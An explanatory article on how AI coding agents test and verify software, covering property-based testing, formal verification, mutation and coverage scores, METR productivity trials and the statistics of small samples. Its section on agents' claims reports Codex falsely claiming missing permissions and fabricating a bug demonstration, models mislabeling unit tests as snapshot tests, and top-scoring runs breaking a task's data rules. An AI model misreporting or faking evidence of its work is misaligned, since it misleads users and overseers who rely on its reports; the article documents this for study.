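# How Well AI Coding Agents Test and Verify Software: Benchmarks and the Limits of Anecdote

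## What does an agent have to do to test or verify a program?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands to finish a programming task. Given a request for a new function or a description of a fault, it inspects the existing code, changes it, runs it, reads the output and tries again. Someone then has to check that the program does what it should. Programmers do this by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results, or by formal verification, which means proving with a computer's help that the program is correct on every input. Agents now attempt both, and researchers have begun to measure these skills separately from code writing, mostly in studies from 2025 and 2026.

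A language model alone only turns text into text. Its scaffold is the software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands are examples. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the scaffold (the model's instructions and tools) from the harness (the loop that runs the model), but many developers use the words interchangeably. For measurement, the terminology matters less than the fact that a score reflects the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions.

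Many agents have an effort level, a setting for how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI, the maker of Codex, offers levels from none through low, medium and high to xhigh and max, though not every model supports all of them. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), Claude models at higher levels read more files, run more tests and double-check more of their work before they stop. Some users also add a skill file, a file of written instructions that the agent may load for a kind of task such as testing. Results vary even when the prompt and settings stay the same. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and the same prompt can produce working code in one run and broken code in the next.

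### A sorting function that loses elements

Quicksort is a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one element, the pivot, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts those two groups in the same way. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, a set of test-writing tasks for agents, use a faulty quicksort as their introductory example. The fault concerns elements equal to the pivot. In Python it looks like this:

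```python
def quicksort(items):
    if not items:
        return []
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]    # should be >=
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

On the list [3, 1, 2], the function takes 3 as the pivot, puts 1 and 2 in the smaller group, and correctly returns [1, 2, 3]. On [2, 1, 2], it takes the first 2 as the pivot. The other 2 is neither smaller nor larger, so it goes into neither group, and the function returns [1, 2]. The output always contains each distinct value exactly once.

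The most common kind of test is example-based: it has a fixed input and a fixed expected output.

```python
def test_examples():
    assert quicksort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
    assert quicksort([5, -1, 0]) == [-1, 0, 5]
```

The faulty function passes because neither list has a repeated value. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, explains example-based testing with three other short lists, and none of those has a repeat either. The paper adds that such gaps are common because a programmer who misses a special case when writing the test probably also missed it when writing the code.

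Adding [2, 1, 2] to the test would expose the bug, provided that the author also wrote down the right answer. The oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right, which here is the expected output. If the author runs the faulty function and copies its output, [1, 2], into the test, the bug becomes part of the oracle. The test then passes on the faulty program and would fail on a repaired one. Yossi Kreinin, whose comments appear in Luu's September 2026 experiment on coding agents, *agentic testing*, thinks that fixed inputs and outputs encourage this mistake in people and machines alike. Someone who has to judge outputs for inputs not known in advance must at least work out what "correct" means.

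### Testing a rule on many inputs

A property-based test checks a general rule, called the property, on many inputs produced by a generator. The following test uses Hypothesis, the main Python library for this technique. Its documentation calls a generator a "strategy".

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given
from hypothesis.strategies import integers, lists

@given(lists(integers()))
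def test_sorting(items):
    out = quicksort(items)
    assert all(out[i] <= out[i + 1] for i in range(len(out) - 1))
    assert Counter(out) == Counter(items)
```

The line that starts with @ attaches a generator of integer lists to the test. The first assertion checks that the output is sorted in ascending order. The second checks that it contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. By default, the library tries 100 inputs.

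Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the idea in one formula. Let f be the program, X the set of possible inputs, pre(x) the condition that x is a valid input, and P the property. The test samples inputs in order to check the claim

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

This means that the property holds between the input and the output for every valid input. Sampling can refute this claim by finding a single counterexample, but it cannot prove the claim because X is usually far too large to test in full.

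Suppose the generator produces [7, -3, 12, 7, 40]. The faulty quicksort returns [-3, 7, 12, 40], which is missing one 7, so the second assertion fails. Hypothesis then shrinks the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails the test. The test still fails after it removes 40, 12 and -3, which leaves [7, 7]. Replacing the sevens with zeros gives [0, 0], for which the function returns [0]. No shorter list fails, because a shorter list has no duplicates. A programmer who sees [0, 0] as the failing input will almost certainly see that the function mishandles equal elements.

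Both assertions are necessary. The faulty function's output is always in ascending order, so a test with only the first assertion would pass on every list. Naziri and colleagues make the same point about a quicksort that drops elements, and call a check of order alone a partial oracle. The weakness is easy to overlook. The property-based test that Maaz and colleagues print beside their examples checks only order. The first example in the Hypothesis documentation also compares the sets of input and output elements, but a set ignores repeats, so [0, 0] and [0] count as equal. On lists of integers, the faulty quicksort satisfies the assertions in both tests.

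The generator can be at fault too. If it produced only lists without repeats, the test would never fail, even though the two assertions would be correct. A generator can also produce inputs that the function was never meant to handle. The Hypothesis tutorial extends a sorting test from integers to decimal numbers, and the test starts to fail on lists such as [1.0, nan, 0]. The failure is a false alarm, because nan ("not a number") has no defined place in an ordering. Writing a property-based test therefore requires a property worth checking, an oracle that captures all of it, and a generator that covers the valid inputs, including the awkward ones.

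### Related techniques

Fuzzing means running a program on many random or mutated inputs, often checking only for crashes. It needs almost no knowledge of what the program should compute, so it would miss the quicksort bug, which never causes a crash on short lists.

In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two or more implementations and compares the results. For example, comparing quicksort with Python's built-in sorted function on [0, 0] exposes the bug. The method misses mistakes that all the implementations share.

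Metamorphic testing doesn't need a second implementation. It compares the outputs of two calls whose inputs differ in a known way. For instance, adding another copy of an element to a list should make the sorted list one element longer, and the faulty quicksort breaks that rule on [0] and [0, 0]. Whether the test catches a bug depends on the relation chosen. Shuffling the input should leave the output unchanged, and the faulty quicksort satisfies that rule, so a test based on shuffling would miss the bug.

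Mutation testing evaluates the tests instead of the program. The tester plants small faults in the code and checks whether any test fails. Changing >= to > in a correct quicksort produces the bug above, and the two-line example-based test still passes. From that result, the test's author would learn that the test needs a list with a repeated value.

In test-driven development (TDD), the programmer writes the tests first, confirms that they fail, and then writes code until they pass. Willison (2026), in *Red/green TDD*, recommends it as a short instruction that gets better results from coding agents. Writing the tests first does not by itself make them better. A programmer who began with the two example lists above could still write the faulty quicksort, see both assertions pass, and stop.

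### Proving a program correct

Formal verification replaces the sample of inputs with a proof about all of them. It starts from a specification, a statement of what the program must do, written in logic that a computer can check. For a sorting function with input x and output y, the specification has two clauses:

- yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every position i that has a successor;
- every value v occurs in y exactly as often as in x.

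These are the two assertions of the property-based test, now stated for every possible list. The next step is to prove that the code satisfies them. For the repaired quicksort, with >= in place of >, the proof is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is trivial. For a longer list, both groups are shorter than the list, so we can assume that the function sorts them correctly. The function also eventually stops because the groups keep shrinking. Everything in the first group is below the pivot and everything in the second is at or above it, so the joined list is in order. Each element other than the pivot belongs to exactly one group, so the counts agree.

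With > instead of >=, the last step is false because an element equal to the pivot belongs to neither group. No valid proof exists, so a verifier, the program that checks proofs, would reject any attempt without anyone having to think of the input [0, 0].

Vericoding means generating code along with a machine-checked proof that it meets a given formal specification. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, gives the model a description in ordinary language, a formal specification and the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs). The model must write the implementation and whatever the verifier needs to accept it, which may include loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop) and lemmas (intermediate results).

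How much of the proof the model must write depends on the verifier. Dafny and Verus pass most routine steps to an SMT solver, a program that automatically answers many questions of logic and arithmetic. The model supplies the invariants and hints that the solver cannot find. In Lean, an interactive theorem prover, the model must write more of the proof itself.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so wrong code can pass if the specification is too weak. Such a specification is called vacuous. Zhao and colleagues note that if a sorting specification doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input, a function may return any sorted list. The faulty quicksort would then pass verification, and so would a function that always returns the empty list.

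What the proof is about also matters. Dafny, Verus and Kani can all establish facts about the code that will actually run. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus checks programs written in Rust. Kani, a model checker for Rust, explores the code's possible executions, usually up to a limit on how often a loop repeats.

TLA+, Alloy and Spin usually check a separate model of the program or its design, which the user writes. The tool searches the model's possible states for a violation of the stated rules. This can expose a design mistake before anyone has written the code, but it doesn't show whether the code follows the model. For example, a model of quicksort might divide the remaining elements into "those below the pivot" and "all others". That model keeps every element and passes every check, even though the Python function drops some.

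Lean can be used either way. In AlgoVeri, the models write the algorithm itself in Lean and prove it correct there. In Luu's experiment, the agents had to write their program in Rust, and those told to use Lean mostly proved arithmetic facts alongside the program. An agent that "used Lean" therefore may not have proved anything about the program.

### What an evaluation may measure

Researchers can measure four things to judge how well an agent tests or verifies programs, and an agent may do well on one and badly on another.

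A researcher can observe whether an agent chooses a technique without being told to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models from late 2025 on the same 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. The prompt recommended testing edge cases and left the rest to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of the tasks and MiniMax M2 in 98.6%. Jing and colleagues found that no run used the Hypothesis library when the prompt did not mention property-based testing, although in those runs the agent would have had to install it first.

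The agent also has to carry out the technique properly when the prompt asks for it. An agent asked for property-based testing could nominally comply by generating thousands of lists and checking only that quicksort returns a list. Even simple requests have uneven effects. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt for four of the models to encourage or discourage new test files. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing them as requested on between 36.8% and 93.2% of tasks. Luu's agents were told to use mutation testing, but they mostly did ordinary testing with a little modification of the code.

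The quality of the resulting tests or proofs also matters. The order-only test of quicksort and the test with both assertions are each property-based tests, but only the second finds the bug. Researchers can measure this difference by planting faults and counting how many the tests expose, or by using the fail-to-pass rule, which credits a test only if it fails on the buggy program and passes on the fixed one. A proof's quality depends on whether it establishes something about the program that could plausibly have been wrong.

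Finally, the researcher can ask whether the finished program is more correct, usually by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The other measures can't settle this, because an agent may write a correct quicksort at the first attempt without testing it, or find a bug with an excellent test and then repair it badly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks while hardly ever writing a test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote test files in 97.6% of the tasks, solved 63.4%. The two models differ in much besides testing, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of testing. Comparing each model with itself under changed prompts gives better evidence. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four models.

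## Why are practitioners' reports weak evidence of how well agents test?

Programmers who use coding agents every day disagree about whether agents can test. Luu reports both opinions in his 2026 essay *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Every engineer he had talked to who cares about software quality rated the tests that agents write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. One of them, the compiler engineer Em Chu, describes the agents' standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Chu finds agents especially weak at adversarial testing, such as trying every combination of features to see what breaks. The programmer Gary Bernhardt, whom Luu quotes in his September experiment, complains that agents' test suites rely too heavily on mocking, which replaces real parts of a program with stand-ins.

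Luu has also seen engineers rave about the tests they get from prompts as short as "Write tests". When he looked into why, he found that they had done essentially no testing before.

### Different baselines

The two groups could be describing the same tests. The example-based test of quicksort that checks only [3, 1, 2] and [5, -1, 0] would be a real improvement for a programmer who had no tests, because it would catch a function that crashed or returned the list unsorted. A tester who routinely tries lists with repeated values would see at once that it misses the bug. Both could report honestly, but someone who didn't know their baselines would learn little from either report.

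Luu's experience with fuzzers shows how the same work could earn an agent praise or criticism, depending on which results someone reports. As of June 2026, he found that an agent's fuzzer would turn up real and often serious bugs within minutes on most projects. But when he looked at what the fuzzers were trying to test, they missed basic things he would expect even a hasty human author to cover.

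He acknowledges that his baseline is unusual. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a processor company. When he left in 2013, about 1,000 machines there were generating and running tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Someone with that background will probably find most tests poor, including those that people write.

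People also need different levels of reliability. Luu imagines an AI system that solves an open mathematical problem once in 100 attempts and produces gibberish the other 99 times. A mathematician would be delighted with it, but a code reviewer that was right once in 100 attempts would be useless. The acceptable error rate also depends on how many agents are running. In Luu's work, an agent broke a clear standing instruction about once per 100 days of agent work. Someone who supervises ten agents and reads their output can tolerate that. With 1,000 agents and nobody checking, the same rate would mean about ten violations a day.

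Judging tests takes skill as well. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI models, told Luu that language models are good at producing counterfeits, and that experts can tell a counterfeit from the real thing. Tests are easy to counterfeit because weak and strong tests both pass on correct code. They give different results only when the code is wrong, and a bug that the tests miss goes unnoticed until somebody runs into it. The less experience people have with testing, the less able they are to notice what an agent's tests leave out.

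### Missing details and selective reporting

Most reports leave out the model, the effort level or the prompt, and any of these can change the result. Sometimes the person reporting doesn't know them. Bittker describes a common mistake in which a user is amazed by a new model and later discovers that the old one was still running. Even Luu, who takes more care than most, identifies the model in one of his main stories only as "maybe 5.0 or 5.1".

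When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Luu collected what people wrote about it online. Some preferred GPT-5.4 because the newer model wandered off task and cost more. Others found GPT-5.5 cheaper because it made fewer mistakes that it had to fix, or because it worked well enough at a lower effort level. Luu compared the models on three small tasks. Two asked an agent to speed up a piece of WebAssembly code, and the third, Game AI, asked for a program that plays the game Lost Cities. On the first optimization task, GPT-5.4 got better results and was much cheaper. On Game AI, GPT-5.5 was so much better that its high effort setting beat GPT-5.4's xhigh at about the same cost. Luu could find support for each of the conflicting claims in these three tasks alone.

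A higher effort level did not reliably help either. As effort increased, GPT-5.6 Luna's results got steadily worse on the first optimization task and steadily better on Game AI. A report that omits the effort level may therefore be wrong for a reader who uses the same model on a similar task.

The prompt matters at least as much. Dennis Snell and his teammate Jon Surrell tried a version of Luu's randomized testing process and, with fairly little effort, found bugs in their own code, the major browsers and the HTML specification. Luu says that people who adopted the process found bugs that plain requests to "test more" did not uncover. Snell also once spent a frustrating day sorting through bad bug reports that Anthropic had produced with its Mythos model and sent to his employer. Luu blames the lack of a process for rejecting false reports, because he himself was getting reports with no known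 false positives from a model he thought somewhat weaker. Taken separately, Snell's two experiences would support opposite conclusions about how well AI finds bugs, but the procedure around the model probably explains more of the difference than the model does.

Advice about agents also goes out of date quickly. Luu's agents used to break the rules in their instruction file a few times a day. Yossi Kreinin suggested adding a line telling them to reread the file whenever the scaffold compressed a long conversation, and the violations fell to one every week or two. Later the line no longer seemed necessary. Luu can't tell whether the companies had built the same fix into their products or whether the line had never worked and he had been unlucky for a while. When he moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, several fairly reliable habits stopped working or became much less reliable, although he thought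 the newer model was more capable overall.

The reports people see are also a biased selection. Luu observes that wild claims spread further than precise ones, and that many of the people making positive claims have a financial interest in AI companies. Even honest users are more likely to post a remarkable result than an ordinary one, and a remarkable result is more likely to be flawed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how strong this effect can be. They paired three agents with two open-weight models (models anyone can download) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. In ten of the 312 runs, the finished program broke the task's rules about which data it could use, and those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores.

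### Agents' claims about their own work

Many reports rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In mid-2025, Luu asked Codex to find the commit (a recorded change to the code) that had introduced a user interface bug, and gave it a range of dates. Codex first named a commit from after that range, which could not have been the cause, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and eventually a plausible one. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove that theory, Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed the commit as the cause.

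He then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment, with the full application running. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked the permissions and offered a recording made with Playwright, a browser automation tool. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. He was still suspicious, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand on both versions. It turned out that Codex had fabricated the demonstration by building an artificial browser environment that produced the expected failure and recording that instead of the real application.

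Luu had asked for stronger evidence at each step, from a statement to a test to a recording, but all of it came from the agent whose claim was in doubt. The video showed a real test run, but it was worthless as evidence because the agent had also chosen what to run the test on. Luu's manual check worked because he ran the actual application, which the agent had not prepared.

Less dramatic mismatches are common enough to distort ordinary reports. The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu that on one project he asked agents for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a stored copy. Several models produced ordinary unit tests (small tests of single functions) instead, with a message that described them as snapshot tests. A user who read only the message would have reported that agents can write snapshot tests.

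Making agents run code does help. When Luu asked agents only to explain a bug, roughly half of the explanations were completely wrong, even after several rounds of independent analysis. Most of the wrong explanations disappeared when he told the agents to test their hypotheses by running code. These are his rough figures from his own projects, so they have the same weaknesses as other practitioners' reports.

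### Self-reports compared with measurements

A randomized trial from 2025 offers a rare chance to compare developers' impressions with measurements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects that they already knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the design. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took two hours each on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was available, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated the change in working time:

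S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%. After the study, they believed that it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

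The time data also came from the developers, who recorded how long they had spent on each task. They were good at judging which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which nobody can observe on a single task, because a developer who has just finished a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

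The trial measured speed and did not score anyone's tests, so it is evidence only about how reliable self-reports are. Still, developers' opinions about testing probably deserve no more trust than their opinions about speed. A developer who says "the agent's tests are better than mine would have been" is also comparing something real with something imagined. A clock can at least measure how long the real work took, but developers have no similar way to measure the bugs that a test suite misses.

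The 2025 slowdown was measured with models that are now several generations old, so it does not describe current tools. The developers also knew their large, mature projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to future models. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and said that the data gave an unreliable picture.

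| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. According to METR (2026), the true speedup is probably larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the average over the remaining tasks will understate its effect.

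METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Enthusiasts are overrepresented among people who post about agents but were underrepresented in this trial, so selection can bias the evidence in either direction.

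METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times. This figure compares two AI models, so it does not show how much time either one saves over working without AI.

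Self-reports remain much more optimistic than the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

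### How much a few runs can show

Even if a user has a fair baseline, a complete record of the settings and an accurate measurement, the next run may turn out differently. Luu's test of "caveman mode" illustrates this. Caveman mode is an add-on that makes an agent write in very short phrases to save tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. According to its description, it saves 65% or 75% of tokens and triples the agent's speed. Luu's colleagues recommended it several times, as did a popular programming channel on YouTube. One enthusiast on Reddit admitted to having no way to benchmark it before and after.

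He ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort with and without caveman mode on the first optimization task. In the table, a speedup of 1.0 means the agent's changes made the code no faster.

| Runs averaged | Mode | Speedup of the code | Cost in dollars | Agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caveman | 1.027 | 12.10 | 8 min 51 s |
| 1 | Standard | 0.987 | 23.10 | 14 min 9 s |
| 2 | Caveman | 1.0 | 12.45 | about 9 min |
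| 2 | Standard | 1.0 | 40.38 | 17 min 57 s |
| 50 | Caveman | 1.03 | 17.97 | 13 min 46 s |
| 50 | Standard | 1.01 | 24.21 | 16 min 52 s |

After one run, caveman mode seemed to produce better code for about half the price. After two runs, the code was equally good with or without it, and the apparent saving had grown to 69%. After 50 runs, the saving was 26%, and caveman mode's code was slightly better. Someone who stopped after two runs would have concluded that the advertised saving was accurate and overestimated the real one by more than a factor of two.

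The lead in code quality may be chance even after 50 runs. On this task, speedups from standard GPT-5.5 at xhigh had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.075. If caveman mode varies as much, the standard error of the difference between two 50-run averages is 0.075 × √(2/50) = 0.015, and the observed difference is only about 0.02. With one run of each, it is 0.106, more than twice the 0.04 difference that made caveman mode look better.

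The advantage in quality then reversed on the other tasks. In a Bayesian analysis, the probability that caveman mode really gave better code was 0.96 for the first task, 0.17 for the second optimization task and 0.04 for Game AI. When Luu added more models and effort levels, he found no consistent pattern and decided that caveman mode wasn't worth using. More runs reduce the uncertainty about one task but don't show whether the result will hold on another. Luu compares people who choose a model or a trick after one good result to gamblers with lucky socks, an idea he credits to Matt Mullenweg.

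His tasks were rough, since he spent only about 15 seconds on each prompt, but more careful studies have found the same kind of variation. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that repeated runs of a typical pairing varied more than the averages of the six pairings did. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimated that it would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell them apart reliably.

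An agent's score on a whole benchmark varies less between runs than its result on a single task, because much of the variation averages out. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Of the 32 test points, however, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A programmer who tries an agent once on one task may therefore see a result that a second run would not repeat.

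Average scores still vary enough between runs to matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), by Bjarnason and colleagues, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The share of problems solved in a single pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from pass to pass. Many papers announce improvements of two or three points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of how such a lead can arise. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, but it led by 0.300 on one of them, and nobody had repeated the runs.

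For results that either pass or fail, the expected error is easy to calculate. If an agent's true success rate is p and someone observes n independent runs, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is 22 percentage points for five runs, 11 for 20 runs and 5 for 100 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

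The formula fails when every run succeeds, because putting the observed rate of 100% in place of p gives an error of zero, which would mean that five successes in five runs prove the agent perfect. A better approach is to ask how low the true rate could be without making the result very surprising. An agent with success rate p succeeds five times in a row with probability p⁵. Setting p⁵ = 0.05 gives p = 0.55, so five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%, at the usual one-sided 95% level.

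Selective reporting makes a perfect record even weaker evidence. Suppose 20 people each try this agent five times. The probability that at least one of them sees five successes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That person has the best story to post, and readers don't see the other 19 people's results.

Comparing two agents takes more data because both results are uncertain. Suppose one agent succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%, and a user runs each of them five times. The better agent comes out ahead in only about half of such comparisons. In 26% of them the worse agent wins, and the rest are ties. The standard formula for the number of runs needed for each agent is

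n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, n is about 385 runs per agent, or 770 in total. Telling 50% from 90% takes only about 17 runs per agent. A user who keeps count of results on comparable tasks can therefore detect a very large gap between two agents in daily use, but not a gap of ten points.

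### What an anecdote can establish

An anecdote can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The fabricated video Luu reported shows that a recording from an agent isn't enough to confirm a bug. Snell and Surrell's results show that people who direct agents well can find unknown bugs in some of the most widely used software. Neither case tells us how common these outcomes are. An absence of failures is weak evidence too. If a user checks 20 of an agent's bug reproductions and finds no fabrications, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the five successes.

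An anecdote is most useful when other people can check it. Anyone who has the program can rerun a failing input to confirm a bug, so they don't have to rely on the judgement of the person who found it, as they do when someone reports that "the tests were great."

Practitioners' reports can also suggest questions worth measuring. METR still considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to experiments because they are cheap, apply to many kinds of work and can cover things that are hard to measure in other ways. The recommendations for caveman mode were poor evidence that it worked, but they gave Luu a reason to test it. The complaints about agents' tests are more specific than those recommendations. Researchers can use planted bugs to test Chu's claim that agents don't look for difficult cases, and they can read the test files to check Brandon's claim that agents describe one kind of test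 and write another.

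## How is an agent's test writing scored?

Evaluations of agents' tests mostly use three scores. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Under the fail-to-pass rule, a test counts if it fails before a bug is fixed and passes afterwards. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. A test can score perfectly on one of these and zero on another.

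### Four tests of one function

The faulty quicksort described earlier loses repeated values, so it returns [1, 2] for the list [2, 1, 2]. An agent might write any of these tests for it:

```python
def test_no_check():
    quicksort([3, 1, 2])

def test_no_repeats():
    assert quicksort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]

def test_wrong_value():
    assert quicksort([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 2, 1]    # expects descending order

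def test_repeats():
    assert quicksort([2, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 2]
```

| Test | Lines run | On the faulty program | On the repaired program | Fail-to-pass credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test_no_check | 6 of 6 | passes | passes | no |
| test_no_repeats | 6 of 6 | passes | passes | no |
| test_wrong_value | 6 of 6 | fails | fails | no |
| test_repeats | 6 of 6 | fails | passes | yes |

All four tests reach 100% coverage, because sorting any non-empty list runs every line of the function. Tests can't catch a fault in a line they never run, so low coverage reveals a gap in the testing. But high coverage shows only that the lines ran, and an agent told to raise it can do so with tests like test_no_check, which asserts nothing. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports test suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%.

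Only test_repeats earns fail-to-pass credit. The requirement to pass on the repaired program excludes test_wrong_value, which fails on the faulty program because its expected value is wrong, not because of the bug. When Jing and colleagues gave agents an open-ended prompt to find bugs, wrong expected values accounted for 59% of the failures they sampled.

A weak test can still earn the credit. The assertion `len(quicksort([2, 1, 2])) == 3` fails before the repair and passes after it, but it would also pass on an incorrect repair that returned the list unsorted. The rule uses only two versions of the program, so it doesn't show whether the test would pass or fail on other attempted fixes. It also requires a bug that somebody has already found and fixed.

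### Ten planted faults

To calculate a mutation score, the tester starts from the repaired quicksort and plants one fault at a time. Here test_no_repeats runs against ten altered versions:

| Change to the repaired quicksort | Result for [3, 1, 2] | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Return None for an empty list | crash | yes |
| Return [] for every non-empty list | [] | yes |
| Put elements above the pivot in the smaller group | [3] | yes |
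| Put elements at or below the pivot in the larger group | [1, 3, 1] | yes |
| Join the groups in reverse order | [3, 2, 1] | yes |
| Leave the pivot out of the result | [] | yes |
| Skip the element after the pivot | [2, 3] | yes |
| Drop elements equal to the pivot (the original bug) | [1, 2, 3] | no |
| Put elements equal to the pivot in both groups | [1, 2, 3] | no |
| Use the last element as the pivot | [1, 2, 3] | no |

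The test catches seven of the ten faults, a mutation score of 70%. Adding test_repeats catches both faults that involve equal elements and raises the score to 90%. No test of the output can catch the last fault, a different choice of pivot, because it changes the order of the work but not the sorted list of integers that the function returns. A planted change that leaves the program's behaviour the same is called an equivalent mutant. If the tester excludes it, the first test scores 7/9, or 78%, and the two tests together score 100%.

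Equivalent mutants are a problem in practice because no procedure can recognise all of them. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe them as a source of extra work and bias in mutation testing. Some researchers now use a language model to identify them. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens the tests of an existing benchmark, the model's classifications matched human judgements on 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

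Invalid tests, by contrast, inflate the score. On the ten versions above, test_no_check catches only the crash. But test_wrong_value fails on nine, including the harmless one, and passes only on the version that sorts in descending order, so it would score 90%, more than the correct test_no_repeats. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards every test that fails on the correct program before counting the faults caught.

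The score also depends on how hard the planted faults are to catch. The first seven faults in the table break quicksort on most lists, so one basic test scores 70% but misses the bug a user would encounter.

### Do coverage and mutation scores predict bug finding?

Coverage and mutation scores are useful only if they indicate how well tests find real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* for 11 language models, mostly from 2025, on 318 methods with known bugs in Java projects. The models wrote 101,123 tests from single prompts, without an agent's tools. Each model received every method twice, once with the bug and once with it fixed.

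When the models saw the fixed code, both scores helped compare models. Models with higher average branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision in the code, also had higher mutation scores (a correlation of 0.82). Within a single model's suites, however, the correlation between coverage and real bugs caught was typically below 0.2. A team that uses one model would therefore learn little from a rise in its tests' coverage.

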